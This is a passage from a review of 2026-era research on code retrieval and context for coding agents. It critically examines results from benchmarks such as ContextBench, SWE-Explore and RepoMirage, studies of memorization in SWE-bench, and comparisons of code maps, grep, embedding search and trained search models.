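Qin and Xie also tested whether the files an agent starts with affect what it finds. They ran GPT-5.5 in Codex on 45 samples, 15 from each of the first three tasks, with the same restricted tools and a limit of 16 calls. Only the starting files differed. The agent began with no files, random wrong files, files chosen by one of three search methods, or the gold files. At the end, it had to submit a set of three files.

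| Starting files | F1 of final files | Runs that reached a gold file | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 51% | 3.7 |
| Random wrong files | 0.34 | 73% | 8.5 |
| Text search | 0.40 | 80% | 6.2 |
| Embedding search | 0.37 | 76% | 5.5 |
| Embedding search and repository map combined | 0.40 | 80% | 5.4 |
| Gold files | 0.63 | 100% | 4.2 |

Most surprisingly, starting agents with random wrong files raised the share of runs that reached a gold file from 51% to 73%, or from 23 runs to 33. These agents also made more than twice as many tool calls as agents that started with no files. Many of the misses without starting files may therefore have happened because the agent stopped early, not because it couldn't find the file.

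Even when given the gold files, the agent reached an F1 of only 0.63. This is partly due to the scoring, since most samples have only one or two gold files, and a set of three files that includes one gold file scores at most 0.5. The agent ran only once per sample and starting condition, so the small differences between the search methods mean little.

Qin and Xie used the issues with no right answer to test search tools, not agents. They set each tool to return nothing when its best match scored below a threshold. On the real issues, the threshold made all three tools less successful overall. A keyword-based tool, for example, handled 50% of the samples correctly when it always returned files and 29% with the threshold, because it returned nothing for too many searches that did have an answer.

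### Several valid fixes, one answer key

A bug often has more than one correct fix, but annotators for *CONTEXTBENCH* started from the developers' fix. To see how much this matters, the team took 82 tasks with two or three equivalent patches that all passed the tests, and traced a gold context from each patch. The contexts had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.95, which is the code two contexts share divided by the code that appears in at least one of them. At this level, two contexts of 100 lines each would share about 97 lines.

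This is reassuring for small variations on the same fix, but less so for fixes that take a different approach, because the team compared only patches that were equivalent in meaning. The 82 tasks are also just 7% of the benchmark, and the paper doesn't explain how the team chose them.

*From Finding to Fixing* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026) found more variation. It looked at 1,095 cases in which one model had fixed the same SWE-bench Verified bug at least twice, with or without hints about its location. The fixes changed different files in 12% of the cases and different lines in 39%. The 39% figure is compatible with a similarity of 0.95, because two fixes to different lines of one function require much the same background reading. When fixes change different files, a single answer key is more likely to be unfair.

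Fixes by different models probably vary more. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) compared patches from four models with the developers' own, and 77% of its cases had at least two different correct solutions. But different solutions can change the same places in the code, so this figure isn't an error rate for answer keys.

The problem is greatest when the key contains only the files that the developers changed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used such a key for bugs that need changes in several places, and counted a success only if the agent edited all of those files. Codex succeeded on 75% of the bugs and Claude Code on 66%. The paper states that an agent can't produce a correct fix if it misses one of these files, but also that equivalent patches may change different files. These statements can't both be true in general, so some of the recorded failures may have been valid fixes. The key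 in *CONTEXTBENCH* should be fairer, since it also includes code that the fix depends on.

*CORE-Bench* (2026) built its answer key by rerunning tasks with an agent and having a model pick out the useful code from what the agent had read. Its team then checked whether access to this extra code led to more resolved tasks than access to the edited code alone. This tests directly whether the marked code is useful, but the key can contain only code that the original agent opened.

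### Results from newer models

Few directly comparable scores exist for newer models. In March 2026, the ContextBench leaderboard still listed only the four models from the paper. The closest substitute comes from Shi and colleagues, who recorded whether agents opened at least one of the files the developers had changed. On SWE-bench Verified without hints, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-v4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did so in 97–99% of runs, taking between 1.6 and 4.9 steps on average.

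GPT-5.6 Luna opened such a file in 99% of its runs but resolved only 73% of the tasks, so it had opened a relevant file in nearly all of its failed runs. Telling it which files to change raised the resolve rate by just 0.8 percentage points.

These results look far better than the misses of 27–35% in *Agent Retrieval Bench*, but the relevant code is easier to find in these tasks. Many SWE-bench issues name it, and the models may have memorized these well-known Python projects during training. When Shi and colleagues rewrote the issues to remove clues about the code's location, GPT-5.6 Luna's resolve rate fell from 73.4% to 68.4%. Giving the model the names of the right files then raised the rate by 4.0 points.

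## What happens when the code an agent can see is controlled

An answer key can show that an agent opened the right code, but not that its patch depended on that code. Researchers can test for that dependence by hiding parts of the repository, adding irrelevant code, giving the agent the functions that need editing, or renaming everything so that the model can't rely on its memory of a well-known project.

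### SWE-Explore: fixing bugs from five pieces of code

*SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits bug fixing into two jobs. An explorer, which can be an agent or a simple search program, receives an issue and returns the five regions of code it ranks as most relevant, each given as a file name and a range of lines. A repair agent then tries to fix the bug seeing only those regions. The harness hides all other files and blanks out the unselected lines in the chosen files, which preserves the line numbers. It then applies the agent's patch to the real repository and runs the tests. The repair agent is always the same, so differences in success should come from the code it received.

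The benchmark contains 848 issues from 203 repositories in ten programming languages. To build the answer key for each issue, the team collected at least two successful runs by strong models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and kept the lines that every run had read. A model then proposed additions from the lines that only some runs had read, and the team checked the result by hand. The resulting core code averages 1,578 lines in 4.3 files, more than three times as many lines as the hand-marked gold contexts in *CONTEXTBENCH*.

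All the agents in the table, including Claude Code, ran on GPT-5.4. BM25 and TF-IDF rank code by the words it shares with the issue, and Potion compares embeddings.

| Explorer | Core files found | Core lines found | Precision (lines) | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (the core itself) | 92.3% | 95.3% | 100% | 59.7% |
| CoSIL | 54.4% | 78.8% | 58.1% | 59.3% |
| Codex | 64.9% | 19.4% | 52.3% | 50.3% |
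| mini-SWE-agent | 64.0% | 15.1% | 53.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Code | 66.7% | 15.4% | 59.8% | 48.0% |
| OpenHands | 64.5% | 17.9% | 48.9% | 47.7% |
| OrcaLoca | 12.9% | 3.3% | 29.5% | 45.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 28.0% | 23.3% | 68.0% | 44.7% |
| LocAgent | 54.0% | 19.1% | 64.2% | 44.7% |
| AweAgent | 68.2% | 14.0% | 57.7% | 41.3% |
| TF-IDF | 14.0% | 4.9% | 11.7% | 26.0% |
| Potion | 8.8% | 2.5% | 5.5% | 23.3% |
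| BM25 | 7.9% | 2.1% | 5.5% | 12.7% |
| Random regions | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 4.7% |

The resolve rates are averages across two repair models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, on a sample of 150 issues. (A caption in the paper mentions only GPT-5.4, but no whole number of successes out of 150 gives 50.3%, while 151 out of 300 does.) With a sample this small, differences of a few points between agents could be due to chance.

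The agents clearly beat the search programs, but the search programs were at a disadvantage because they used the whole issue text as their query. For one scikit-learn bug that the paper examines in detail, their top results were mostly issue templates and instructions for contributors. An agent can instead search for a function name from the issue, then search again if it finds nothing.

Even the ideal context led to a fix only 59.7% of the time, although at least two earlier runs had solved each issue. The repair agents may have needed code outside the core, or they may have failed on issues they would solve on another try. A test with the whole repository visible would help separate these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one.

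### Short answers and whole files

The five general coding agents (Codex, Claude Code, OpenHands, mini-SWE-agent and AweAgent) found about 65% of the core files but only 14–19% of the core lines. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents don't explore broadly enough. But the benchmark scores only what an agent submits, and an agent that reads a lot may still submit little when asked for five regions. When the benchmark counted only the first 500 lines of each answer, recall stayed at 15.1% for mini-SWE-agent and 15.4% for Claude Code, so their answers rarely ran past 500 lines. The core averages three times that length, and when scored as an answer under the same limit, it reached only 57.6%.

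CoSIL's 79% also seems to come from its submitting whole files. In the scikit-learn bug, a function multiplies two 32-bit integers and the result overflows. Codex's first region was the last eight lines of the function, and Claude Code submitted the whole 73-line function with a few smaller regions. CoSIL submitted the entire file and four unrelated files. Zhang and colleagues credit CoSIL's high recall to its search through a graph of the code, but submitting whole files would be enough to explain it.

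Whole files still helped the repair agent. It succeeded as often with the whole files from CoSIL as with the ideal context, even though CoSIL found fewer of the right files than Codex did. A repair agent that can't open anything else benefits from extra code because the explorer may have picked the wrong lines. An ordinary agent can open more code later, so the result doesn't mean that it should read whole files.

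The answer key is biased because it reflects the habits of the agents that produced it. It may include passages that successful agents all read but did not need, although the manual check should have removed the clearest cases. Code that supports a different valid fix counts as a miss. The key may also favour models whose runs went into it, though Gemini 3 Pro, one of those models, found only 37% of the core files when it ran in mini-SWE-agent.

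According to the paper, its scores predict repair well. The best predictor was context efficiency, the share of submitted lines that at least one successful run had also read. Its correlation with the resolve rate was 0.95. Most of that correlation comes from the gap between the search programs and the agents. When calculated from the published averages, it is about 0.91 across all 14 explorers, about 0.32 among the nine agents alone, and 0.06 among the agents without CoSIL. Nine agents are too few for a precise estimate, but the scores evidently offer little help in choosing between two agents.

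OrcaLoca had the oddest result. It found fewer core files than TF-IDF, yet the repair agent fixed 45.3% of the issues with its context and 26.0% with TF-IDF's. OrcaLoca probably returned nothing for many issues, because almost none of its regions were off target but it found useful code in only about a third of the issues. The team also chose the scikit-learn bug partly because all 14 explorers had produced an answer for it, which implies that some produced none for other issues. If OrcaLoca answered more often in the 150-issue sample than in the full benchmark, that would partly explain this result.

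### Removing relevant code and adding irrelevant code

Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the ideal context the repair agent saw, giving it 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the core regions. In a second version, they filled the missing space with random code from elsewhere in the repository. They ran both versions with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini on two sets of 150 issues, one easier and one harder.

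On the easier issues, success stayed low when the agent could see up to half of the core code, then jumped when it could see 75%. Zhang and colleagues infer that the agent needs several pieces of code together before it can find the fix. Random code did the most harm when the agent had no core code, lowering success by 7 to 9 points, and made little difference once the agent had 75% of it. On the harder issues, success varied much less with what the agent could see.

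The experiment suggests that leaving out a needed line does more harm than including an unneeded one. It is weaker evidence that agents need a lot of background code. The average fix changes 1.4 files and the average core spans 4.3, but the team removed regions without separating the code to edit from the code around it. An agent that can't see the faulty function will usually fail however much background it has. Rounding may also have made the jump sharper. An agent can't be shown 75% of two regions, and if the harness showed both, the agent had the complete core.

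Models can fix fewer issues even when they are shown the right files more often. *The Recall Trap* (Adkins and Trapaidze, 2026) tested models without tools, giving them 12 code snippets in a single prompt for each issue in SWE-bench Verified. One setting allowed only one snippet per file, so the snippets came from about 12 files. The other allowed several per file, and the snippets came from about five. A file that needed fixing appeared in 87.8% of prompts in the first setting and 80.6% in the second, but GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 39.2% of the issues in the first and 46.8% in the second.

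This is probably because a single snippet from the right file often misses the lines that need changing, which would also explain why CoSIL's whole files worked so well. But the effect reversed when BM25 chose the snippets (a loss of 3.2 points for the second setting), and Adkins and Trapaidze did not detect it when agents could open files themselves. They also discuss DeepDiscovery, a system that raised the resolve rate on the same benchmark from 70.4% to 78.6% by recovering more context. It had room for tens of thousands of tokens or more, so it could include more files without showing less of each.

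### Supplying the code that needs editing

Giving a model the right files makes it possible to test how well it uses code separately from how well it finds it. In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, Sam-Bodden (2026) used 70 issues from SWE-bench Verified, which were all those whose fixes change at least two files, except one with a faulty test environment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to write each patch in one go, without running anything. It always received the right files, in one of three forms.

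| What the model saw | Issues resolved | Average tokens of code |
|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 19 of 70 | 25,426 |
| Code to edit, plus outlines of the rest | 23 of 70 | 8,629 |
| Code to edit only | 25 of 70 | 6,876 |

The outlines did not help, although Sam-Bodden had predicted before collecting any data that they would. The model did at least as well with the edited functions and classes alone, at about a quarter of the length of whole files.

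The shorter versions had an unfair advantage over whole files because they revealed which code to edit. The two shorter versions can be compared fairly with each other, but they differ by only two issues, which is well within run-to-run variation. When Sam-Bodden repeated the last condition with identical prompts and the model's randomness set to zero, the model resolved 23 issues instead of 25, and the outcome changed on six of the 70. Many comparisons in this field use only one run per task, so they could have the same problem.

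These results and the ones from *SWE-Explore* are compatible if the code to edit matters far more than anything else. Sam-Bodden's test always included that code. An explorer's five regions may omit it, and a longer selection is then more likely to include it by chance. But a model that writes a patch in one go can't follow up on the background code it sees, for example by running a test, so background code may be more useful to a full agent.

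Summaries were a poor replacement for source code. Sam-Bodden used the tests for 15 classes from three Python projects to write three questions about how each class behaves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 27 of the 45 correctly from the source code but only four from a summary, whether Sonnet or a small model had written it. The summaries were about a seventh as long as the code, so longer ones might have done better. In *SWE-agent*-style work the agent can reopen the file, but replacing code with a description risks losing details of how the code behaves.

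Summaries of past work also added little in *SWE Context Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents benefit from experience with related tasks. Ideal summaries of those tasks raised the share of issues GPT-5.3 Codex resolved from 22.6% to 23.9%.

A model can fail to fix a bug even when its prompt contains the right files, if the prompt also contains too much other material. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (2026) describes a test with 100 prompts of 64,000 tokens, each containing every file that needed changing. GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B did not reliably repair the bugs in a single attempt. When GPT-5-nano worked as an agent and chose which files to read, it resolved up to 31% of 100 issues. Both models are small, so the paper's conclusion that such prompts exceed the abilities of current models is too broad.

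### Agents that start with a suggested location

*Can Coding Agents Solve Repository-Level Issues with Rendered Code?* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies whether agents can read code as images, but its text-only runs directly test whether an agent saves time when it doesn't have to search. Before each run, a program searched an index of the repository, and the model used the results to write a short brief on where the problem probably was. The agent started with this brief and could still search for itself.

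| | Ordinary agent | Agent with brief |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5: issues resolved | 70 of 100 | 72 of 100 |
| Qwen3.5: tokens per issue | 4.13 million | 2.91 million |
| Kimi-K2.5: issues resolved | 69 of 100 | 69 of 100 |
| Kimi-K2.5: tokens per issue | 2.68 million | 2.27 million |

The brief made the runs cheaper without making them noticeably more successful. Reading and searching fell from 71% of the agent's actions to 36%, and running tests grew to 55%. The brief was a model's guess and could be wrong, so these runs don't show how much a perfectly accurate location would help. But Shi and colleagues also found little gain for GPT-5.6 Luna, which improved by only 0.8 points when given the names of the right files.

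In another design, one agent located the code and handed a plan to a second agent, which made the edits. Liang and colleagues sorted the Kimi-K2.5 runs by how much of the relevant code the first agent found. When the first agent found most of the code, the second fixed the issue about 82% of the time (these successes made up 54.5% of all runs, and the failures 12.0%). When the first agent found little, the success rate was 24%. Easy issues are easier both to locate and to fix, so some of this difference would exist even if finding more of the code didn't help the second agent.

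In about a third of all failures, the first agent had found most of the relevant code. The editing agent used 1.77 million tokens on average in these runs, many of them on repeated edits and tests, compared with 0.72 million when it succeeded from an equally good start.

### RepoMirage: repositories that require more reading

Agents often solve benchmark issues after reading very little. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *REPOMIRAGE*, found that GPT-5 had looked inside only one file in 53.8% of the SWE-bench Verified issues it resolved. To see how agents cope when they need more, the team altered the repositories in three ways that leave the programs' behaviour unchanged:

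- The file to fix no longer imports a library directly. The import passes through a chain of four extra files.
- The file has a new name, and similar but unused files sit next to it. A folder with the old name forwards to the real one.
- Fixed values that were in the file are now in separate data files.

The team checked that the existing tests still passed and that the developers' fix still worked. Eight models then attempted the original issues in mini-SWE-agent. Their average resolve rate fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, while the average number of files they read rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 75.2% to 63.2%. Qwen3-Coder-Next fell from 69.2% to 42.6%, even though the number of files it read rose from about five to 27.

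A second set of tasks tested the alterations themselves. In some, the agent had to restore a missing link in an import chain, work out which of several similar files the program uses, or match values in a data file to their names. The rest were issues whose fix spans several files. The average success rate was 25.3%. Most of these tasks are new, so the paper's comparison with the original 66.8% doesn't measure the effect of harder reading. The issues spanning several files allow a fair comparison because the task stayed the same, and the models' average on them fell from 34.8% to 17.9%.

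Li and colleagues call the agents' behaviour "exploration drift". After a reading or searching step, the agents were more likely than before to explore again and less likely to edit. But this is almost automatic when agents have more to read. If an agent takes four reading steps and then edits, it explores again after three of the four, or 75%. If it needs 12 reading steps, it explores again after 11 of them, or 92%, even if it understands everything it reads. The fall in the resolve rate is better evidence that the extra reading wasn't fully effective.

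The team also described the alterations to the agents, without revealing which files were affected. GPT-5's success rate rose from 11% to 82% at restoring import chains and from 36% to 61% at identifying the real file. Li and colleagues infer that agents collect the right information but fail to organize it. A simpler explanation is that the agents had no reason to expect these tricks until they read the description. Few real projects place decoy copies beside a working file or route a standard library through four extra files.

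The proposed remedy, RepoAnchor, divides the work between two agents. The first explores without editing and writes down what each relevant file does, how the files depend on one another, what it observed by running code and what is still unclear. The second reads these notes and makes the changes. This improved results for all four models tested, on all four kinds of task. The notes may have helped by organizing what the first agent found, or the extra exploration may have been enough by itself. A fair control would let a single agent use as many tokens as the two combined.

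### Remembering a repository instead of reading it

RepoMirage's new file names may also have hurt performance by making familiar projects harder to recognize. *SWE-Explore* contains a hint that memory matters. On its easier issues, the repair agents, especially GPT-5.4, did better with no code than with a quarter of the core. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model with nothing to read may rely on what it remembers, while a fragment of code distracts it.

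Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested this kind of memory directly in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*. They gave ten models an issue's text and the project's name, but no files, and asked for the path of a file that needed fixing.

| Source of the issues | Correct paths |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 57–71% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 50–68% |
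| Seven other popular Python projects | 53% at most |

The pattern was the same when the team left out issues that mention the path. A correct answer can come from remembering the issue or from knowing how the project is laid out, as an experienced Django developer would. Scores on the newer issues were only about 8 to 10 points lower at either end of the range, so much of the ability seems to be general knowledge of the projects rather than memory of specific issues. The seven other projects include PyTorch and pandas, whose files may simply be harder to guess.

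Another of their tests provides stronger evidence that models remember particular fixes. The team deleted the functions to be fixed from a file and asked the model to write them again, then measured how many of its five-token sequences also appeared in the developers' version. The highest overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified. On newer issues from the same projects it was 18.2%, about the same as on other benchmarks. The team also had models continue files from the lines just before a fix. The models reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% (o3-mini) to 31.6% (Claude Opus 4) of the tasks, although some of these passages may be short enough to guess.

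Unlike these tests, the one Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* had agents work in repositories, which were disguised versions of those in SWE-bench Verified. They mainly renamed each project's files, classes and functions, so Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, could become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the issues, reordered the functions in relevant files and rewrote some of the code without changing what it does. A translation layer showed the agent the new names everywhere, including in the issue, and converted its commands back to the real ones.

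| Model | Original | Disguised | Steps, original | Steps, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46.2 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 20.5 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.3 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 51.0 | 92.4 |

Gemini's drop is the largest partly because the team tested it only on the 300 issues with the strongest signs of memorization. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by two points at most. In the two models whose extra steps the team broke down, more than 80% of those steps were exploration.

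On one Django issue, the agent submitted the same patch in both versions of the repository, but took 37 actions in the original and 217 in the disguised one. In the original, it searched for a method name that resembled the one in the issue, opened the right file and soon had the fix. In the disguised version, it listed folders, searched the tests and built a small example to confirm what the code did.

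Unfamiliar names might make any repository harder to work in, whether or not the model has seen it before. To check, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 issues that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, and took only 8% more steps with it. They conclude that the disguise doesn't make the tasks harder, but the sample is too small to establish this. If the disguise had lowered the resolve rate by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved about 14 or 15 issues, and a gap of that size could easily disappear by chance. The small increase in steps is more convincing, since the disguise made the same model take 76% more steps on SWE-bench Verified.

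For the strongest systems, memorized tasks may inflate the final score only slightly. *BenchChecker* (2026), a tool for judging how trustworthy bug-fixing benchmarks are, removed suspect tasks from SWE-bench Verified and left 174 of the 500. TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed, one of the ten best entries on the leaderboard, solved 78.8% of all the tasks and 74.7% of those that remained. But a larger share of the remaining tasks would take a person more than an hour. If the system's success rate at each level of difficulty had stayed the same, the harder mix of tasks alone would have lowered its score to about 76.3%, so memorization could account for less than two points of the drop.

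A model also won't necessarily use a fix it saw in training. *BenchChecker* examined 30 bugs that leading systems consistently failed to fix even though the models had seen the patch. In 16 of them, the most common failure was that the system never located the faulty code.

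## Which search tools and prepared notes help: comparison experiments

Agents in unfamiliar repositories spend most of their extra steps exploring, so a better search tool or good notes should help. To test this, researchers keep the model and tasks the same and change only how the agent finds code or what information about the project it starts with.

### Five code maps in Claude Code

Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Agents See Code?*, built five searchable maps of a repository and connected them, one at a time, to Claude Code running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Four each cover one kind of information: which definitions sit inside which (the syntax tree), which functions call which (the call graph), which files import which, and the comments and documentation attached to the code. The fifth, a hybrid, combines all four. A map query returns source code,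 not just file names. The baseline agent had only its ordinary tools.

The agents worked on four kinds of task: listing up to ten files that might contain a Linux kernel bug (152 bugs), fixing issues from SWE-bench Pro (253), writing tests that reproduce a reported bug (161) and patching security flaws (166). The table gives the success rate, with the change in token use in brackets. For the Linux bugs, success means the list included the faulty file.

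| Map | Linux bugs | SWE-bench Pro | Test writing | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 71.7% | 49.0% | 44.7% | 28.9% |
| Syntax tree | 75.7% (−25%) | 50.6% (−21%) | 45.3% (+6%) | 25.3% (−4%) |
| Call graph | 77.0% (−32%) | 46.2% (−26%) | 37.9% (+1%) | 34.3% (−10%) |
| Imports | 75.7% (−38%) | 49.4% (−23%) | 42.9% (+6%) | 31.9% (−5%) |
| Documentation | 77.0% (−34%) | 44.3% (−19%) | 47.2% (+9%) | 31.3% (+2%) |
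| Hybrid | 82.9% (−39%) | 50.6% (−17%) | 47.8% (+12%) | 29.5% (−4%) |

The maps helped most with the Linux bugs, where the whole task is searching. The baseline agent opened about eight files per bug, while the agents with maps opened at most about one because they already had the code from the map. The agents with maps still took longer, at 82 to 106 seconds per bug compared with 67 for the baseline.

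Only the hybrid's gain on the Linux bugs is clearly larger than chance would produce. It found the faulty file for 17 bugs that the baseline missed, and missed none that the baseline found. The other maps also each found 17 that the baseline missed, but they missed nine or eleven that it found. But the hybrid was no better than the baseline at picking out a single file. Its first choice was right for 80 bugs, compared with 87 for the baseline.

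Two of the Linux bugs show why a map of one relation, such as the call graph, can help or mislead. In the first, the kernel froze while copying files to a network drive, and the fault was two layers below the file-system code. The agent found the right file by following the call graph, while the baseline still missed it after 42 actions. In the second, a wireless card hung when the computer went to sleep. The driver doesn't load its firmware through a direct function call, so the call graph led the agent to power-management code instead. An ordinary keyword search ranked the right file first.

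The agent successfully patched 57 security flaws with the call graph, up from 48 without it. The graph plausibly helps because the reports often list the functions running at the time of the crash, and the cause may lie in a function that called them. But the agent succeeded on 18 tasks only with the graph and on nine only without it, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight.

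The experiment also pushed agents to use the maps. The prompts encouraged it, and in the repair tasks the harness made agents query the map once before reading files. Some of the fall in reading may be due to these rules. Without them, the agents might have ignored the maps. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) describes a 20-task pilot in which agents had an optional call-graph tool but mostly used `grep`. In the same paper's test on SWE-bench Lite, LocAgent, which searches a graph, scored 23.7 points lower at locating code than an agent that relied on `grep`.

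### Why better search may not produce better patches

An agent can usually fix only the code it has found, so its resolve rate is roughly

p(resolve) = p(find the code) × p(fix it | found)

If an agent finds the right code in 95% of tasks and resolves half of those, it resolves 47.5% of all tasks. A perfect search tool would raise this to only 50%.

The SWE-bench Pro results fit this explanation. Across the five maps, Sepidband and colleagues counted 124 cases in which the baseline solved a task and the agent with a map did not. In 100 of them, the agent with the map edited the right files but wrote a faulty patch. Each agent attempted each task only once, so many of these losses are probably due to chance. An agent writing a test may likewise find the right code easily but fail to write a check that exposes the bug.

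Shi and colleagues tested six published localization methods with three models, on SWE-bench Verified and on Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs. The agent received a method's list of suspicious locations along with the task and could still search for itself. The success rate fell in 17 of the 18 combinations, by up to 4.45 percentage points, and rose by 0.4 points in the other. None of the changes was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The 17 falls are also weaker evidence of harm than they seem, because each baseline was used for three combinations, so one lucky baseline run can produce three falls.

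With the lists, agents reached a relevant file sooner in all 18 combinations and used fewer tokens for the repair in 16. But producing the lists also used tokens, which raised the total in 13 of the 18. For example, OrcaLoca's lists cut GPT-5.6 Luna's repair tokens on SWE-bench Verified by 6.5%, but the total more than doubled.

On SWE-bench Verified, telling GPT-5.6 Luna the cause of a bug helped more than telling it which functions or classes to change. It resolved 73.4% of issues without help, 76.2% with the locations, 77.8% with a description of the cause, and 80.0% with both. A model wrote the descriptions after seeing the developers' fixes, so they may have hinted at the solution even though the model was told not to give such hints. On SWE-bench Pro, where fixes span more files, providing the description along with the locations was no better than providing the locations alone.

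### Text search against embeddings

The makers of coding agents disagree about embedding search, and each has a commercial interest in its position. Cursor, which sells an editor with a built-in embedding index, favours combining embedding search with text search. Anthropic reportedly replaced its index with step-by-step search, which uses the models it sells access to. Comparisons by outsiders are therefore more useful.

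Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embeddings vs. Grep*, first compared the two methods without an agent. They took 1,265 descriptions of code changes from ten Python projects and scored how high each method ranked the files that the developers had edited. When one file is correct and appears at rank r, the score is

1/log₂(r + 1)

so first place earns 1, third place earns 0.5, and anything below tenth place earns 0.

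On issues from SWE-bench Verified, Xue and colleagues' main embedding model averaged 0.532 and BM25, the word-matching method, averaged 0.498. Earlier benchmarks had shown a much bigger lead for embeddings, and they attribute part of that lead to an unfair set-up. Embedding models cut off long files, so researchers split the files into chunks, but BM25 works better on whole files. When BM25 was run on 1,000-character chunks, the gap grew from 0.034 to 0.121.

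The wording of the query can determine which search method works better. One change to pandas, a data analysis library, let users pass a tuple (a fixed list of values) to a function. When the query named the function and described the faulty behaviour, BM25 ranked the right file first and the embedding model ranked it seventh. When the query was the developers' title for the change, which began with "DOC" and ended with "as docs state", those words led BM25 to favour documentation files and rank the right file eighth, while the embedding model ranked it first.

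When a language model added likely function names, file names and error terms to each SWE-bench query, BM25's score rose to 0.613, above the embedding model's original 0.532. The same additions helped the embedding model much less. An agent that chooses its own search terms may benefit similarly, although a model that already knows SWE-bench's popular projects will find the right names more easily there than in a private codebase.

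In the team's test with agents, the choice of search tool made little difference. Using the same model, qwen35-122B, agents edited exactly the right set of files in 13 of 96 tasks with an ordinary shell, 16 with BM25, 14 with embeddings and 17 with a program that chose between BM25 and embeddings for each query. These differences are well within what chance could produce. However, the embedding tool found at least one right file more often than BM25 when the task description contained few rare words, and less often when it contained many.

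An earlier version of this test favored agents with a shell because the answers had leaked. Those agents could read the project's later history, and in eight of 30 runs they opened a later change that covered all the right files. After the team removed that history, their score fell from 33% to 13%, below the 17% scored by agents with BM25. Any comparison that gives only one group of agents a full shell runs the same risk.

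In *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, Aktas (2026) found that agents with an embedding index answered 65.2% of questions about code correctly, compared with 46.2% for agents that sent a subagent to search with `grep`. Each correct answer also cost less than half as much with the index.

But the two designs differed in both the search method and the use of a subagent. Aktas attributes 41.8% of the `grep` design's failures to the hand-off between the main agent and the subagent. Those failures make up about 22% of all the questions, more than the 19-point gap between the designs. A single agent searching with `grep` might therefore have done about as well as the one with the index.

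### Models trained to search

Developers can train a model to use a search tool better instead of changing the tool. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* describes two models that only find code for another agent to use. Cognition trained SWE-grep by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that received a high reward. The reward was the average of two weighted F1 scores, which compared the files and lines the model found with known answers.

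A weighted F1 lets the designer choose whether precision or recall matters more. The usual formula is

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

For example, an agent with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.2 scores 0.50 with β = 2, which favours recall, while an agent with a recall of 0.4 and a precision of 1 scores 0.45. With β = 0.5, which favours precision, they score 0.24 and 0.77. Training a model on this score can therefore teach it to return a lot of code or very little, depending on β. Precision is a reasonable priority if the main agent can search again for anything missing. If it can't, recall matters more.

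SWE-grep gets its speed from searching in parallel. It makes up to eight tool calls at once and takes at most four turns, the last of which is for its answer. Cognition found that raising the limit from four parallel searches to eight cut the number of turns from six to four without hurting the results.

According to Cognition, the models retrieve code as well as leading coding models do, in about a tenth of the time. Cognition sells them as part of its code editor, Windsurf, so it has an interest in this result. The reward doesn't depend on whether the main agent's patch works, and the localization experiments show that faster or more accurate retrieval may leave the resolve rate unchanged.

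Small models may benefit more from embedding search than large ones. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) compared small models trained the same way with either `grep` or `colgrep`, a semantic search tool. The `colgrep` models had a higher file F1 on both benchmarks at every stage of training. After a few hundred updates, they needed only about two searches per task. Semantic search may help small models more because they are worse at guessing which names the programmers used, and it accepts a plain description instead.

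### Short programs that need no search

A model that is given all the relevant code may need no tools. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) planted 610 one-line faults in 144 solutions to programming puzzles. For instance, they changed a minus sign to a plus in a function that calculates the best profit from buying and selling a share. Three models (Sol 6.1, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8) received the faulty program and the puzzle's description, and had to name the faulty line.

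The models found 98.2% to 99.9% of the faults without running anything. The team also rewrote the programs to make them less familiar without changing what they did, for example by renaming variables or adding code that has no effect. The models still found 96.7% to 99.9% of the faults.

In other runs, the models could execute code or step through it in a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and shows the values of its variables. When encouraged to use these tools, Luna 6 improved by 2.1 points on the rewritten programs and Qwen 3.8 by 1.3 points, but they used 15 to 27 times as many tokens. When the tools were optional, the models opened the debugger in at most 6.2% of runs on these programs. They mostly ran short test scripts or read the code, and still got most of the improvement.

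These results are weak evidence about large repositories. The original programs had a median of 8 to 19 lines, depending on difficulty, and all of the code was in the prompt. The models were told that it contained exactly one fault and given a precise description of what it should do. A repository agent must first decide what to read, often from a vague report, and the fault may involve several files. The puzzles also came from a public data set intended for training code models, so the models may have been trained on the correct solutions.

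### Repository instruction files

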